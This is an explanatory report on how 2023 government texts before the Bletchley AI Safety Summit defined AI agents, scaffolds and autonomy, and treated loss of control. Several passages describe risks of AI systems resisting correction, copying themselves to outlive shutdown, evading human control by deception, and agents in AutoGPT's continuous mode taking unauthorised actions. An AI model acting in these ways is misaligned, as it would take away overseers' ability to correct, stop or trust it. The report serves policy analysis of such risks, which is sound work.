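# Autonomous AI agents in government risk assessments before the 2023 Bletchley summit

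## What did officials in 2023 mean by an AI agent?

In 2023 the British government began publishing assessments of the most capable AI systems and the harm they might do. It was preparing for the AI Safety Summit, which brought governments, AI companies and researchers to Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Officials wrote mostly about systems that produce text or images on request, but they also discussed AI agents, meaning systems that carry out many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Officials were interested in agents partly because they worried that people might, in the longer term, lose the ability to direct, correct or switch off AI systems.

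The central text is *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper that the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in October 2023 to inform the summit. The government used "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose models that can do many kinds of task and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. In practice this meant large language models (LLMs), such as OpenAI's GPT-4. DSIT left out powerful single-purpose systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The countries at the summit used almost the same wording in their joint statement, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), but added narrow systems that could cause harm.

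### Producing text and taking action

An LLM is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it on millions or billions of documents. The program predicts the next word, and training adjusts it when the prediction is wrong. A second round of training, on smaller and more carefully chosen data, steers it towards the behaviour its developers want. When someone types in a question, the program calculates a likely next word, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete.

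The UK Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, described the limits of language models in a companion paper, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023). A language model generates a likely sequence of words, with some randomness added, and its training gives it no way to check facts. The model does not change when people use it. It can draw on its training and the current prompt, but not on earlier conversations unless someone adds them to the prompt. Annex A also gave limits on how much text fits in a prompt, about 24,000 words for GPT-4 and 75,000 for Anthropic's Claude.

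A model on its own can write about an action but cannot perform it. If a person asks for train times, it may give a believable timetable without looking anything up. If the person then asks it to save the times, it may say it has done so when no file exists. DSIT's discussion paper distinguished a model without added software, which responds "simply by producing a snippet of text", from an agent, which can take long sequences of actions in pursuit of a goal.

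### How a scaffold turns a model into an agent

The added software, called a scaffold, is an ordinary program that sits between the model and the outside world.

Suppose a person wants a file listing the departure times of trains from Leeds to York between eight and ten tomorrow morning. They type this in as the goal. The scaffold puts the goal in a longer prompt, along with a list of tools (search the web, open a page, write a file, declare the job finished) and an instruction to reply in a fixed format, with a plan followed by one command. Then it sends the prompt to the model.

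On the first turn, the model returns a plan (search for the timetable, read it, write down the times, stop) and a command to search the web for trains from Leeds to York. So far the model has only produced text. The scaffold picks out the command, runs the search, and gets back a page of links. It then records the search and the results in its memory.

On the second turn the scaffold sends a new prompt with the same goal and tools, along with the notes and the links. The model replies with the link to the train company's timetable, and the scaffold fetches the page. On the third turn the prompt includes the text of the timetable, and the model replies with a command to write a file listing four departures. The scaffold saves the file to disk and adds a note that it has done so. On the fourth turn the prompt includes that note, and the model replies that the goal is met and gives the command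 to finish, so the scaffold stops.

The arrangement depends on the model keeping to the format. Yang, Yue and He (2023), in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, tested several models in one scaffold on tasks that included buying specified products in a simulated online shop. Vicuna could not produce replies in the required format and so completed none of the tasks. GPT-4 bought the right product in 24% of 50 attempts and its predecessor GPT-3.5 in 12%, which suggests how much an agent's performance depends on the model inside it. The researchers also found that models did poorly when given only a description of each tool, and considerably better when given one to three worked examples.

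Prompts have a limited length. In 2023, running costs also rose with the square of a prompt's length, and models tended to miss information in the middle of long prompts. Scaffolds therefore store notes outside the model and add only the relevant ones to the prompt. Annex A compared the prompt to short-term memory and the stored notes to long-term memory.

The program can get stuck if the model's second reply names the train company's home page instead of its timetable. The scaffold fetches the home page, which has no train times, and notes only that the page has been opened. The third prompt therefore contains the goal, the tools, the same links and a page without times, so the model is likely to name the same link again. The fourth prompt is then almost identical to the third and produces almost the same reply. The program does not count repeats, and it ends the loop only when the model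 gives the command to finish, which is unlikely while the file is missing. The loop can go on until the person intervenes or the money for using the model runs out.

A note reading "no times on the home page, try another link" would probably have prevented this. A step limit would at least have ended it. Yang and colleagues limited their agents to 20 steps in the shopping tasks.

### AutoGPT

By October 2023, DSIT was calling AutoGPT the most publicised scaffolded agent. AutoGPT is a free, open-source program that runs on GPT-4. A developer using the name Significant Gravitas announced it on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, and invited people to give it "whatever task you like" (reproduced in the trade magazine DirectIndustry, 2023). The Government Office for Science named it together with LangChain, a software library for building applications on language models.

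Yang and colleagues listed what set this style of agent apart. The user gives it a high-level goal at the start and no step-by-step guidance afterwards. At each step the model writes out its thoughts, its reasoning, a plan and a criticism of the plan. The agent can use new tools after brief instructions and a few examples, and it keeps notes in a long-term memory and retrieves them later. A new task needs little beyond a new goal and descriptions of the tools. The criticism is meant to help the model catch its own mistakes, though the train example suggests this helps only if the prompt contains enough to show that a mistake has happened.

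The documentation for Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT* shows that the program was less independent than its reputation suggested. By default it stopped after each action and waited for the user to approve the next command, approve a set number of commands at once, give feedback, or quit. A "continuous mode" removed the approvals, but the developer advised against it, warning that the program might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize". The documentation also described AutoGPT as an experiment, expensive to run and possibly poor at complex business tasks. Officials were similarly cautious. DSIT judged that agents struggled with most tasks, and the Government Office for Science treated a report that AutoGPT had built an app as unverified.

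### The official definitions

Both October papers have a glossary. The entries that matter for agents are these:

| Term | Source | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Discussion paper | "Capable of operating, taking actions, or making decisions without human oversight" |
| AI agents | Discussion paper | "Autonomous AI systems that perform multiple sequential steps", sometimes including browsing the internet, sending emails or instructing physical equipment, to try to complete "a high-level task or goal" |
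| Scaffold | Discussion paper | "Software program that structures the information flow, leaving the model itself unchanged" |
| Agency | Annex A | The ability to "autonomously perform multiple sequential steps" to try to complete "a high-level task or goal" |
| Autonomy | Annex A | "The ability to operate, take actions, or make decisions without direct human oversight" |

The two papers agree closely, although DSIT treated an agent as a kind of system, while the Government Office for Science treated agency as a property that a system can have to a greater or lesser degree. Under both definitions, a system only has to try to complete its goal, so AutoGPT is still an agent when it gets stuck in a loop looking up train times.

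Officials were less consistent about human involvement. DSIT wrote "human oversight" in its glossary but "human intervention" in a footnote defining the same word, and the Government Office for Science wrote "direct human oversight". Someone who leaves AutoGPT in continuous mode and watches the screen, ready to stop it, is overseeing the program without intervening, so the program meets DSIT's footnote but arguably not its glossary entry. In its default mode, where the user approves every command, AutoGPT meets neither while it runs. It still qualifies because the glossary entry requires only that a system have the capability, and AutoGPT was capable of running without approvals.

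The UK government had used "autonomy" more loosely earlier in the year. Its March white paper on AI regulation defined AI by two characteristics: adaptivity, because AI systems learn patterns from data that people often cannot easily see, and autonomy, because some of them make decisions without a human's "express intent or ongoing control". Its examples of autonomy included a customer service chatbot and a program that turns a written prompt into a picture. By October, DSIT was contrasting autonomous agents with models that merely answer requests. The government presented the white paper to Parliament the day before AutoGPT was announced, so the definition could hardly have been written with AutoGPT in mind.

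DSIT also described scaffolds in two slightly different ways. The body of the discussion paper describes them as structuring the flow of information "of an AI model", while a footnote describes them as structuring the flow "between multiple copies of an AI model". The glossary entry specifies neither, though its example is AutoGPT, whose scaffold prompts GPT-4 to hand sub-tasks to other copies of itself.

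A copy here is a separate series of requests to the same model. In the train example, the scaffold might have one copy write the plan and another do the searching, and pass the results between them. Read strictly, the footnote would exclude the simpler agent described above, which uses a single series of prompts. The wording in the body includes that agent, but would also include software that few people would call an agent, such as a chat program that passes sums to a calculator. In both versions, the scaffold leaves the model itself unchanged. A programmer can therefore build an agent from another company's model with only paid access to it, as Significant Gravitas did with GPT-4.

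### The official texts of 2023

Neither of the October papers that supply these definitions is government policy. DSIT stated in the discussion paper that the paper represented neither a policy position of the government nor the views of the outside experts who had commented on it. The Government Office for Science put "Not a statement of government policy" at the head of Annex A, which drew on conversations with more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. By contrast, the white paper set out the government's own proposals, and the Bletchley Declaration is a statement agreed between governments.

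In order of date, the main texts are:

- 29 March 2023: the government presented its white paper on AI regulation to Parliament.
- 7 September 2023: Hogarth (2023), in *Frontier AI Taskforce*, gave a first progress report on the Taskforce, the research team that the government had set up that year. Ian Hogarth was its chair.
- 25 October 2023: DSIT published the discussion paper, according to its page on the government website. A UK government press release gives 26 October, and the PDF has a different title, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023). With it came Annex A and Annex B, "Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025", which drew partly on intelligence assessments.
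- 30 October 2023: Hogarth (2023) gave the Taskforce's second progress report, two days before the summit.
- 1 November 2023: 28 countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, which the UK government (2023) announced on the summit's opening day.

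## How did loss of control become a subject for governments in 2023?

In March 2023 the British government included one sentence about existential risk from AI, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, in a long white paper. Six months later it made loss of control one of the two subjects of an international summit. During those months, officials in the United States, China and the G7 group of large advanced economies wrote about different parts of the same problem, but none wrote about AI agents as such.

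### From the white paper to the summit's scope

*A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the UK government's 2023 white paper, described AI by two characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy. The reasons for including autonomy were mainly legal. The government argued that autonomy makes it difficult to assign responsibility for outcomes. Together, the two characteristics can make it hard to "explain, predict, or control" what a system produces, which matters most in decisions about someone's health or in legal rulings.

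Control in this sense concerns a system's outputs. One of the government's examples was a triage program that suggests likely causes of a patient's symptoms and recommends treatment. A hospital that cannot predict the program's recommendations has a problem of control, but its staff can still switch the program off. When officials referred to a "loss of control" later in the year, they meant that people could not switch the system off. The government did not discuss that possibility in the parts of the white paper that set out its framework for the UK. The six illustrative risks there all involved somebody misusing a tool or a tool doing its job badly or intrusively: deepfake pornography, an AI assistant that recommends a dangerous activity, unfair loan decisions, household devices that gather private conversations, disinformation, and cyber attacks.

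The UK government came nearer to the later idea of loss of control in its principle on accountability, where it wrote that AI systems can decide how to reach a goal in ways that nobody programmed or foresaw. This describes AutoGPT too, but the government concluded only that organisations should make clear who is accountable for a system's behaviour. It also proposed a central team to assess AI risks across the economy and monitor "high impact but low probability" dangers, such as existential risk from artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system able to match people at most intellectual work. The government promised no action on this risk beyond monitoring, and added that a pro-innovation approach means tolerating some risk.

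Ministers also thought it was too early for specific rules on language models. They suggested the government could monitor how much computing power developers used in training, and noted that developers were working on alignment, which means getting a model to behave as people intend.

On 24 May Rishi Sunak, the Prime Minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In their joint statement, which the UK government published as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they recorded discussing risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". They did not explain how AI might threaten humanity's existence or how likely they thought it was, and they did not mention control, autonomy or agents. The company heads agreed to work with the Foundation Model Taskforce, later renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. The Prime Minister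 was now discussing a risk that, eight weeks earlier, the government had treated as something for a future team of officials to monitor.

Sunak announced the summit two weeks later, on 7 June. In its press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the UK government cited a warning from "dozens of leading experts" that AI might endanger humanity as pandemics or nuclear weapons do. The warning was a one-sentence letter about the risk of extinction. ITPro Today, in *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023), reported that hundreds of scientists and technology executives signed it and described policymakers at the time as panicking. But the government described the summit's purpose broadly, as considering the risks of AI "including frontier systems" and agreeing ways to reduce them. The release does not mention loss of control, and a good part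 of it concerns investment in Britain and scholarships for students.

In *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the event first published on 25 September and last updated on 31 October, the UK government narrowed the summit's scope mainly to two categories of risk. The first was misuse, which it illustrated with biological attacks, cyber attacks and interference with critical systems. The second was loss of control, which it described only as the danger that might come from highly capable systems "that we would seek to be aligned with our values and intentions".

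That description does not state the harm. Readers must infer that something goes wrong when alignment fails, and the government neither gave an example of how or when that might happen nor mentioned agents. The glossary refers readers to the white paper for the meaning of "AI", but the white paper used "autonomy" too loosely for officials to distinguish a chatbot from a program like AutoGPT. A month later, DSIT's discussion paper made that distinction and gave a fuller definition of loss of control, which covers both people handing over decisions and systems resisting correction.

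In a late October speech before the summit, Prime Minister Sunak listed AI escaping human control among the risks, alongside weapons of mass destruction and disinformation, according to the trade news site AIwire (2023). He announced the AI Safety Institute in the same speech.

### The United States and the G7

In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven leading AI companies, published in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to have their models red-teamed, which means that testers deliberately try to make a system do harmful things, and to give "significant attention" to a list of subjects. The list covers biological, chemical and cyber risks and societal risks such as bias. It also includes "the effects of system interaction and tool use", such as the control of physical systems, and the capacity of models to copy themselves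 or "self-replicate".

Tool use and self-copying both matter for agents. An agent acts through its tools, and a program that can copy itself to another computer may keep running after someone shuts down the original. The White House gave no reason for including self-copying and did not mention agents or human control. It also set no standard for the tests, so a company could keep its promise by examining self-copying and publishing whatever it found.

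The companies' voluntary commitments to the White House applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 named as examples. This left a gap for agents built by adding scaffolds to existing models. If a programmer had written a better scaffold for GPT-4 in August 2023, the resulting agent might have done jobs that AutoGPT had failed at in April, but the commitments would not have required a test because the model was the same. The promise did cover "models or systems", which suggests that companies were to test a model together with its tools, but only when the model itself was new. Eight more companies joined on 12 September, as the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

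The G7 governments adopted much of this list in their voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, which the European Commission published on 30 October as *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023). The full text, also available from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes the phrase "system interaction and tool use" and a line on models copying themselves or "self-replicating". The wording is so close that the drafters probably worked from the American text.

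The G7 governments added interference with critical infrastructure to the passage on tool use and placed the passage under risks to health and safety. They listed models that train other models alongside models that copy themselves. They also asked developers to consider whether one event could set off a chain reaction that harms an entire city or sector. The G7 code covers the most advanced AI systems in general, so it has no equivalent of the American exemption for models already on sale. Like the Americans in July, the G7 governments left out agents and human control.

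President Biden brought human control into an American text on the same day. His *Executive Order 14110* (2023) created a legal category called the "dual-use foundation model". A model belongs to it if it meets several conditions at once:

- Its developers trained it on broad data, generally without people labelling the data by hand.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.
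- It works across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs well, or somebody could easily modify it to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyber attacks; and permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight" by deception or obfuscation. Experts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, treated these as the three national security risks that the order's definition highlights (CNAS, 2023).

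The clause on evasion is unclear about who is evading whom. In the other two examples, a person uses the model to do harm, so by analogy the clause would cover someone who uses a model to hide activity from the authorities. The more natural reading is that the model itself deceives the people in charge of it, which is close to what the British government meant by loss of control. The White House did not clarify this in the order's definitions, which also do not define AI agents.

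Biden's order used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence. It told the Secretary of Commerce to require companies that were developing such models, or intended to, to report the results of their red-team tests. Until the government's standards agency issued guidance on testing, the reports had to cover biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of "software or tools to influence real or virtual events", and "self-replication or propagation". This interim list did not include tests of whether a model could mislead its overseers, although that ability was part of the order's definition of such models.

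The order also set a temporary reporting threshold, which applied to any model that a company trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological data. Scaffolds do not add to the operations used in training, so if agents had improved only because of better scaffolds, companies would not have had to file a new report. The July commitments had the same weakness.

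The order lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, along with many of Biden's other orders, as the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, explains in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It also notes that some tasks in a 2026 executive order on advanced AI resemble those in the revoked order.

### China

Chinese officials raised the issue of control earlier than the British did, and in stronger terms. On 18 July, the UN Security Council held a briefing on AI that the British government had promised in June. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, warned there against AI becoming a "runaway wild horse". He called on countries to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur", and to preserve people's ability to "press the stop button at critical moments". AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces his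 speech as *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023).

Zhang spoke of a stop button two months before the British government published the scope of its summit, and losing that button is a fair summary of what a loss of control would mean for people. He probably meant something broader than the British did, however. He mentioned risks beyond human control in the same sentence as "autonomous machine killing", and he was addressing a body that deals with war and peace, so he was at least partly talking about weapons.

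President Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The text of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which the ministry posted two days later, calls on AI researchers and developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It no longer includes a stop button, and it lists control alongside explainable systems and accurate data. It calls for testing according to levels of risk but does not connect the tests to control, and it does not mention tool use, self-copying or agents. Much of the rest is about diplomacy. The ministry objected to "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and to attempts to disrupt the global AI supply chain.

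### How the texts compare

The table covers the five main texts on advanced AI that governments issued between July and the eve of the summit.

| Text | Tool use | Self-copying | Human control | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July commitments | Yes | Yes | No | Voluntary promises by companies |
| UK government, September scope paper | No | No | Yes | Agenda for a summit |
| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, October initiative | No | No | Yes | Proposal to other countries |
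| Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, G7 code of 30 October | Yes | Yes | No | Voluntary guidance |
| White House, executive order of 30 October | Yes | Yes | Yes | Legal force until January 2025 |

The July commitments and the G7 code concern behaviour that an evaluator can test for. For example, an evaluator can give a model access to a server and see whether it installs a copy of itself there. The British and Chinese texts concern an outcome, loss of control, and an evaluator could not work out from those texts alone what to test. Biden's order covers both self-copying and loss of control, in separate sections, but does not explain how the first might lead to the second.

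### Who shaped the British agenda?

Loss of control had moved onto the British agenda quickly, and people disagreed about why. Laurie Clarke gave one explanation in the headline of a Politico report, "How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans". After the summit, an opinion piece in the online magazine Spiked, *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023), put it most bluntly, declaring that "weirdos" had "captured Westminster". Spiked included among them followers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and of longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. It argued that these groups would have stayed obscure without money from Silicon Valley billionaires, naming Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur convicted of fraud. According to Spiked,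 this money made the groups respectable, and by June the government was treating a science-fiction danger as the most pressing issue of the day.

More than 100 civil society organisations made a better case in an open letter to Sunak on 30 October, because it did not rely on claims about hidden motives. The campaign group Connected by Data coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group, and announced it in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023). The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and Liberty. In a passage that UNI Global Union, an international trade union federation, quotes, they called the summit a "closed-door event" preoccupied with remote existential risks. They added that the corporations that built the systems were now trying to shape the rules. Kate Bell of the TUC said that AI was already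 making decisions about who gets hired and fired, and that working people had no seat at the table.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the large technology companies, later argued in *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* that concern about existential risk had often pushed aside a long list of material harms, and had drawn attention away from passing new policy and enforcing existing law. This objection would hold even if everyone who worried about loss of control was sincere. The publication also cites Clarke's report.

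The government's own publications give the critics some support. The May statement came from a meeting between ministers and three company heads. In its June announcement, the UK government quoted five company executives, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but nobody from a university, a trade union or a campaign group.

The AI industry had also used the word "frontier" before the summit. Infosecurity Magazine, in *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, reported that four AI companies launched an industry body in July and defined frontier models as those that exceed the most advanced existing ones. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, called the term "an undefinable moving-target term" that kept existing models out of regulation. His complaint fits the American commitments of July,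 which exempted the models then on sale, better than it fits the summit. The British definition closely resembles the industry's but covers models that "match or exceed" the best of the day, so GPT-4 was within the summit's scope.

Before the letter appeared, the UK government had answered the criticism that the summit's scope was too narrow. It wrote in its scope paper that its choice of subjects was "not to minimise the wider societal risks" such as misinformation, bias and job losses from automation. The OECD, the Council of Europe, the G7 and other bodies were already working on these risks, and the British white paper dealt with them at home. The summit was meant to cover something those bodies did not. The government also defended the guest list of about 100 people, saying that a two-day event needed a small, focused discussion.

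Sunak argued instead from the size of the possible harm. Existential risk was not something people needed to be "losing sleep over right now", he said in remarks reported by Computer Weekly, but if it did materialise the consequences "would be incredibly serious". This is very close to the white paper's judgement in March that such risks were high in impact but low in probability. His government had apparently kept its estimate of the danger but changed its mind about how much attention it deserved.

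Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, replied to a similar accusation two years later, in a dispute with David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. Its spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that AI had enormous potential for science and economic growth but also posed "unprecedented risks", and that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view. By this account, the foundation was funding nonpartisan work on a problem that many people already took seriously. The May 2023 letter on extinction partly supports this reply, since hundreds of people from science and industry signed it.

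The claim that donors or companies put loss of control on the agenda is hard to establish from the official texts. The texts show that the companies had early and privileged access to the Prime Minister, which is good reason for suspicion, but not what anyone asked for or what ministers would otherwise have done. Two facts count against the strongest version of the claim. The government had listed existential risk in the white paper before Sunak met the company heads in May, and China's ambassador was calling for a stop button in July, when the British government had not yet published anything on loss of control. Donors or companies could still have influenced the government's emphasis, which is mostly what changed between March and September.

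The letter's complaint about present harms is stronger. The government answered that other processes were handling those harms. The main British one was the white paper, which gave its principles no legal force at first and left existing regulators to apply them. It gave someone who had lost a job because of a faulty algorithm no new right or route to redress. The signatories therefore had reason to doubt that other processes were dealing adequately with their concerns.

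The UK government arranged four official consultation events before the summit, with the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, the trade association techUK and the Royal Society. They took place between 11 and 25 October, after the government had published the summit's scope, so participants could influence only how the summit treated its two subjects. The Secretary of State for science and technology also held a roundtable with civil society groups.

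The UK government's analysis was broader than its summit agenda. Its discussion paper covers societal harms as well as misuse and loss of control, according to the accompanying press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. After the summit, the Academy of Medical Sciences and three other national academies urged governments to address both the immediate effects of AI and the longer-term concerns about existential risk, in *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, viewed the government's choice more favourably in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*. It judged that Britain had defined the scope precisely and that the summit had made a substantive contribution, though it too noted the controversy over long-term risks.

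In its later response to the public consultation on its white paper, the UK government grouped together "societal harms, misuse risks, and autonomy risks". It listed societal harms, the critics' subject, first and used "autonomy" in place of loss of control. In March 2023 it had applied the same word to customer service chatbots.

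## What did the UK discussion paper say agents could and could not do?

The UK government's discussion paper covered agents in a short section headed "Frontier AI models can be augmented with tools to make them more autonomous". The section first contrasted a model that only returns text with an agent that acts "without requiring human involvement", then assessed what agents could do.

DSIT wrote in late 2023 that agents "currently struggle to perform most tasks" because they often get stuck in loops and cannot correct themselves, or fail at a crucial step. It added that scaffolds still let models do some entirely new things, and gave four examples with references to research.

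### The four examples

The first example was finding specific information on the internet, for which DSIT cited a report by ARC Evals, a research group that tests models for dangerous abilities. Elsewhere in the discussion paper, DSIT cited the same report as evidence that agents were inconsistent at listing the top ten BBC news articles and could not identify a company's newest employees. Both tasks require finding specific information online, so agents could evidently do this only some of the time.

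The second example was organising parties in a simulated town. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, ran 25 characters on OpenAI's ChatGPT, with a scaffold that stored each character's memories and wrote its daily plans. They gave one character, Isabella, the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days, twelve others heard about it and five turned up. Of the seven who stayed away, three said they were busy and four said they were interested but had made no plan to go. The researchers wanted believable characters, as in a video game, and asked human judges to rank how believable the characters' answers were, which is an easier standard to meet than completing a task.

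DSIT cites two studies for its third example, solving complex problems in survival games. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) connected GPT-4 to Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make increasingly advanced tools. Their scaffold prompts GPT-4 to choose a suitable next task, write code for it, and revise the code after reading any error messages. It saves working code in a library for reuse. The agent found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other agents in the comparison. It was the only agent to make a diamond tool, which it did in one of three runs.

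*SPRING* (Wu, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on Crafter, a simpler game of the same kind. GPT-4 first read the academic paper that introduced the game, then answered nine fixed questions before every move, such as which objects were nearby and whether it had what each action required. It scored 27.3%, compared with 14.5% for the best program that had learned the game by trial and error over a million steps, and 50.5% for human experts.

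The last example was supporting the synthesis of chemicals. Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes (2023), in *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models*, connected several copies of GPT-4 to laboratory equipment. According to Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, the agent could take a single instruction such as "Synthesize Ibuprofen", search the web, work out a procedure, and write code for a liquid-handling robot and instructions for the people in the laboratory. People still did part of the work, so DSIT's word "support" was accurate.

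In the games, the town and the laboratory, researchers had written a scaffold for each particular setting, so someone who downloaded AutoGPT could not have expected similar results. When Wang and colleagues adapted AutoGPT to play Minecraft, it needed 135 rounds on average to make an iron tool, while Voyager needed 21. Both used GPT-4. The comparison may be a little unfair, because AutoGPT was not designed for games. But it suggests that the successes on DSIT's list came from specialised agents, and that the verdict that agents struggled with most tasks applied to general ones.

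### Cheap improvements to finished models

DSIT then made an argument that matters more for scaffolded agents than the examples do. It listed five ways in which people could improve a model after its developer had finished the main training:

- better prompts, such as asking the model to think "step by step", which improves its answers to maths and logic problems
- better tools, such as web browsers, calculators and robot controls
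- better scaffolds, which might help an agent notice its own mistakes or remember more
- new data for fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on carefully chosen examples
- teamwork between several AI systems.

The argument that DSIT built on this list can be set out as premises and conclusions:

1. These improvements can greatly raise what a finished model can do.
2. They need little computing power compared with the original training.
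3. Many people have access to finished models.
4. Therefore many people could cheaply raise the abilities of the most advanced models.
5. Developers test a model before release, without the improvements that other people will make later.
6. Therefore tests before release may understate what the model will be able to do.

DSIT did not state the point about when to test models, but the paper's conclusion depends on it. If the argument is right, testing a model once, when it is new, is not enough. The American commitments of July 2023 asked for little more than this one-time testing.

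### What evidence was there in 2023?

For the size and cost of the improvements, DSIT relied mainly on a paper that Davidson and colleagues published in December, after the summit. Davidson worked at Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's foundation, though the paper's figures come from other researchers' experiments.

To compare very different kinds of improvement on one scale, Davidson and colleagues asked how much extra training would have had the same effect. Suppose a better prompt raises a model's test score from 60% to 70%. If reaching 70% without the new prompt would have taken five times as much computing power in training, the prompt has a "compute-equivalent gain" of 5. The gain is C′/C, where C is the computing power used to train the model and C′ is the computing power needed to reach the improved score without the improvement.

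Some of their estimates are below. The one-time cost is the computing power used for fine-tuning, as a share of that used for the original training. The running cost is the cost of each use of the improved model relative to the original.

| Improvement | Gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine (Toolformer) | More than 20 | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
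| Prompting a model to think step by step | More than 9 | None | 10 times |
| Putting a model in an agent scaffold (LATS) | More than 10 | None | About 80 times |
| Generating 100 answers and choosing the best with a second model | More than 26 | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the improvements had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. This is good evidence that people could substantially improve finished models, at least on particular tests. But the gains are narrower than the unit suggests, because extra training tends to make a model better at most things, while a calculator helps only with arithmetic.

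The figures for scaffolds were the weakest. Davidson and colleagues could calculate a gain for only one of the three kinds of scaffold in their table, the agents. They based it on a set of programming problems on which GPT-3.5 with the LATS scaffold beat GPT-4 with a simple prompt, and on their estimate that GPT-4 had taken ten times as much computing power to train. Nobody outside OpenAI knew the true figures. They also noted that their scale cannot measure an ability that the model on its own lacks entirely, such as playing Minecraft.

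The two game studies are more direct evidence, because the researchers removed or replaced parts of their agents and compared the results. In these games, agents did well only with both a good scaffold and a strong model. Wu and colleagues measured reward, a count of achievements adjusted for health, as well as the game score. Their full agent earned a reward of 12.3, compared with 2.4 without the nine questions and 3.3 with the questions but with GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4. Wang and colleagues found that their agent collected 5.7 times as many different items when GPT-4 wrote the code as when GPT-3.5 did.

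The claim that improvements are cheap was true of computing power but less true of other costs, such as human labour, which Davidson and colleagues left out. In one project they reviewed, people had to label 800,000 steps of reasoning, which would have taken thousands of hours. Park and colleagues needed about a year to build their scaffold, and thousands of dollars to run 25 characters for two simulated days. They thought the time involved might deter some people from building such agents for harmful purposes.

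That protection probably lasts only until somebody publishes a scaffold, because later users then get much of the benefit of the first builder's work for the price of running the model. Park and colleagues put their code online, but Boiko and colleagues at first held back their code and prompts because of safety concerns. The Minecraft study shows how easily one scaffold can benefit another. AutoGPT failed at all four of the new tasks that Wang and colleagues set it, but once they gave it Voyager's library of saved code, it made a compass in two attempts out of three and succeeded once at each of two other tasks.

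The premise that people could access models was the least controversial. AutoGPT had already been built with no more than paid access to GPT-4, and some developers released their models for anyone to download. DSIT concluded that many people could improve models "provided they have easy access" to them.

DSIT had the least evidence for its claim that researchers and users frequently discover surprising abilities that testing before release had missed. Its only reference was a paper showing that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". That is a surprising weakness rather than an ability, and DSIT cited the same paper for a weakness a few paragraphs later. The claim therefore rested on reasoning alone, but the reasoning was sound. OpenAI could not have tested GPT-4 inside AutoGPT before releasing it, because AutoGPT appeared about two weeks afterwards.

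### How much have scaffolds added since?

Later evidence supports the claim that scaffolds can raise a finished model's abilities. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares how well the strongest model of the day solved a public set of software engineering problems with a minimal scaffold and with the best scaffold built outside AISI. The gap was largest in late 2024, when the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. A new model with a minimal scaffold usually failed to match the best agent built on the previous generation of models. AISI has since seen signs that the gap is closing, but could not tell whether scaffolds had become less useful or the problems had become too easy to show a difference.

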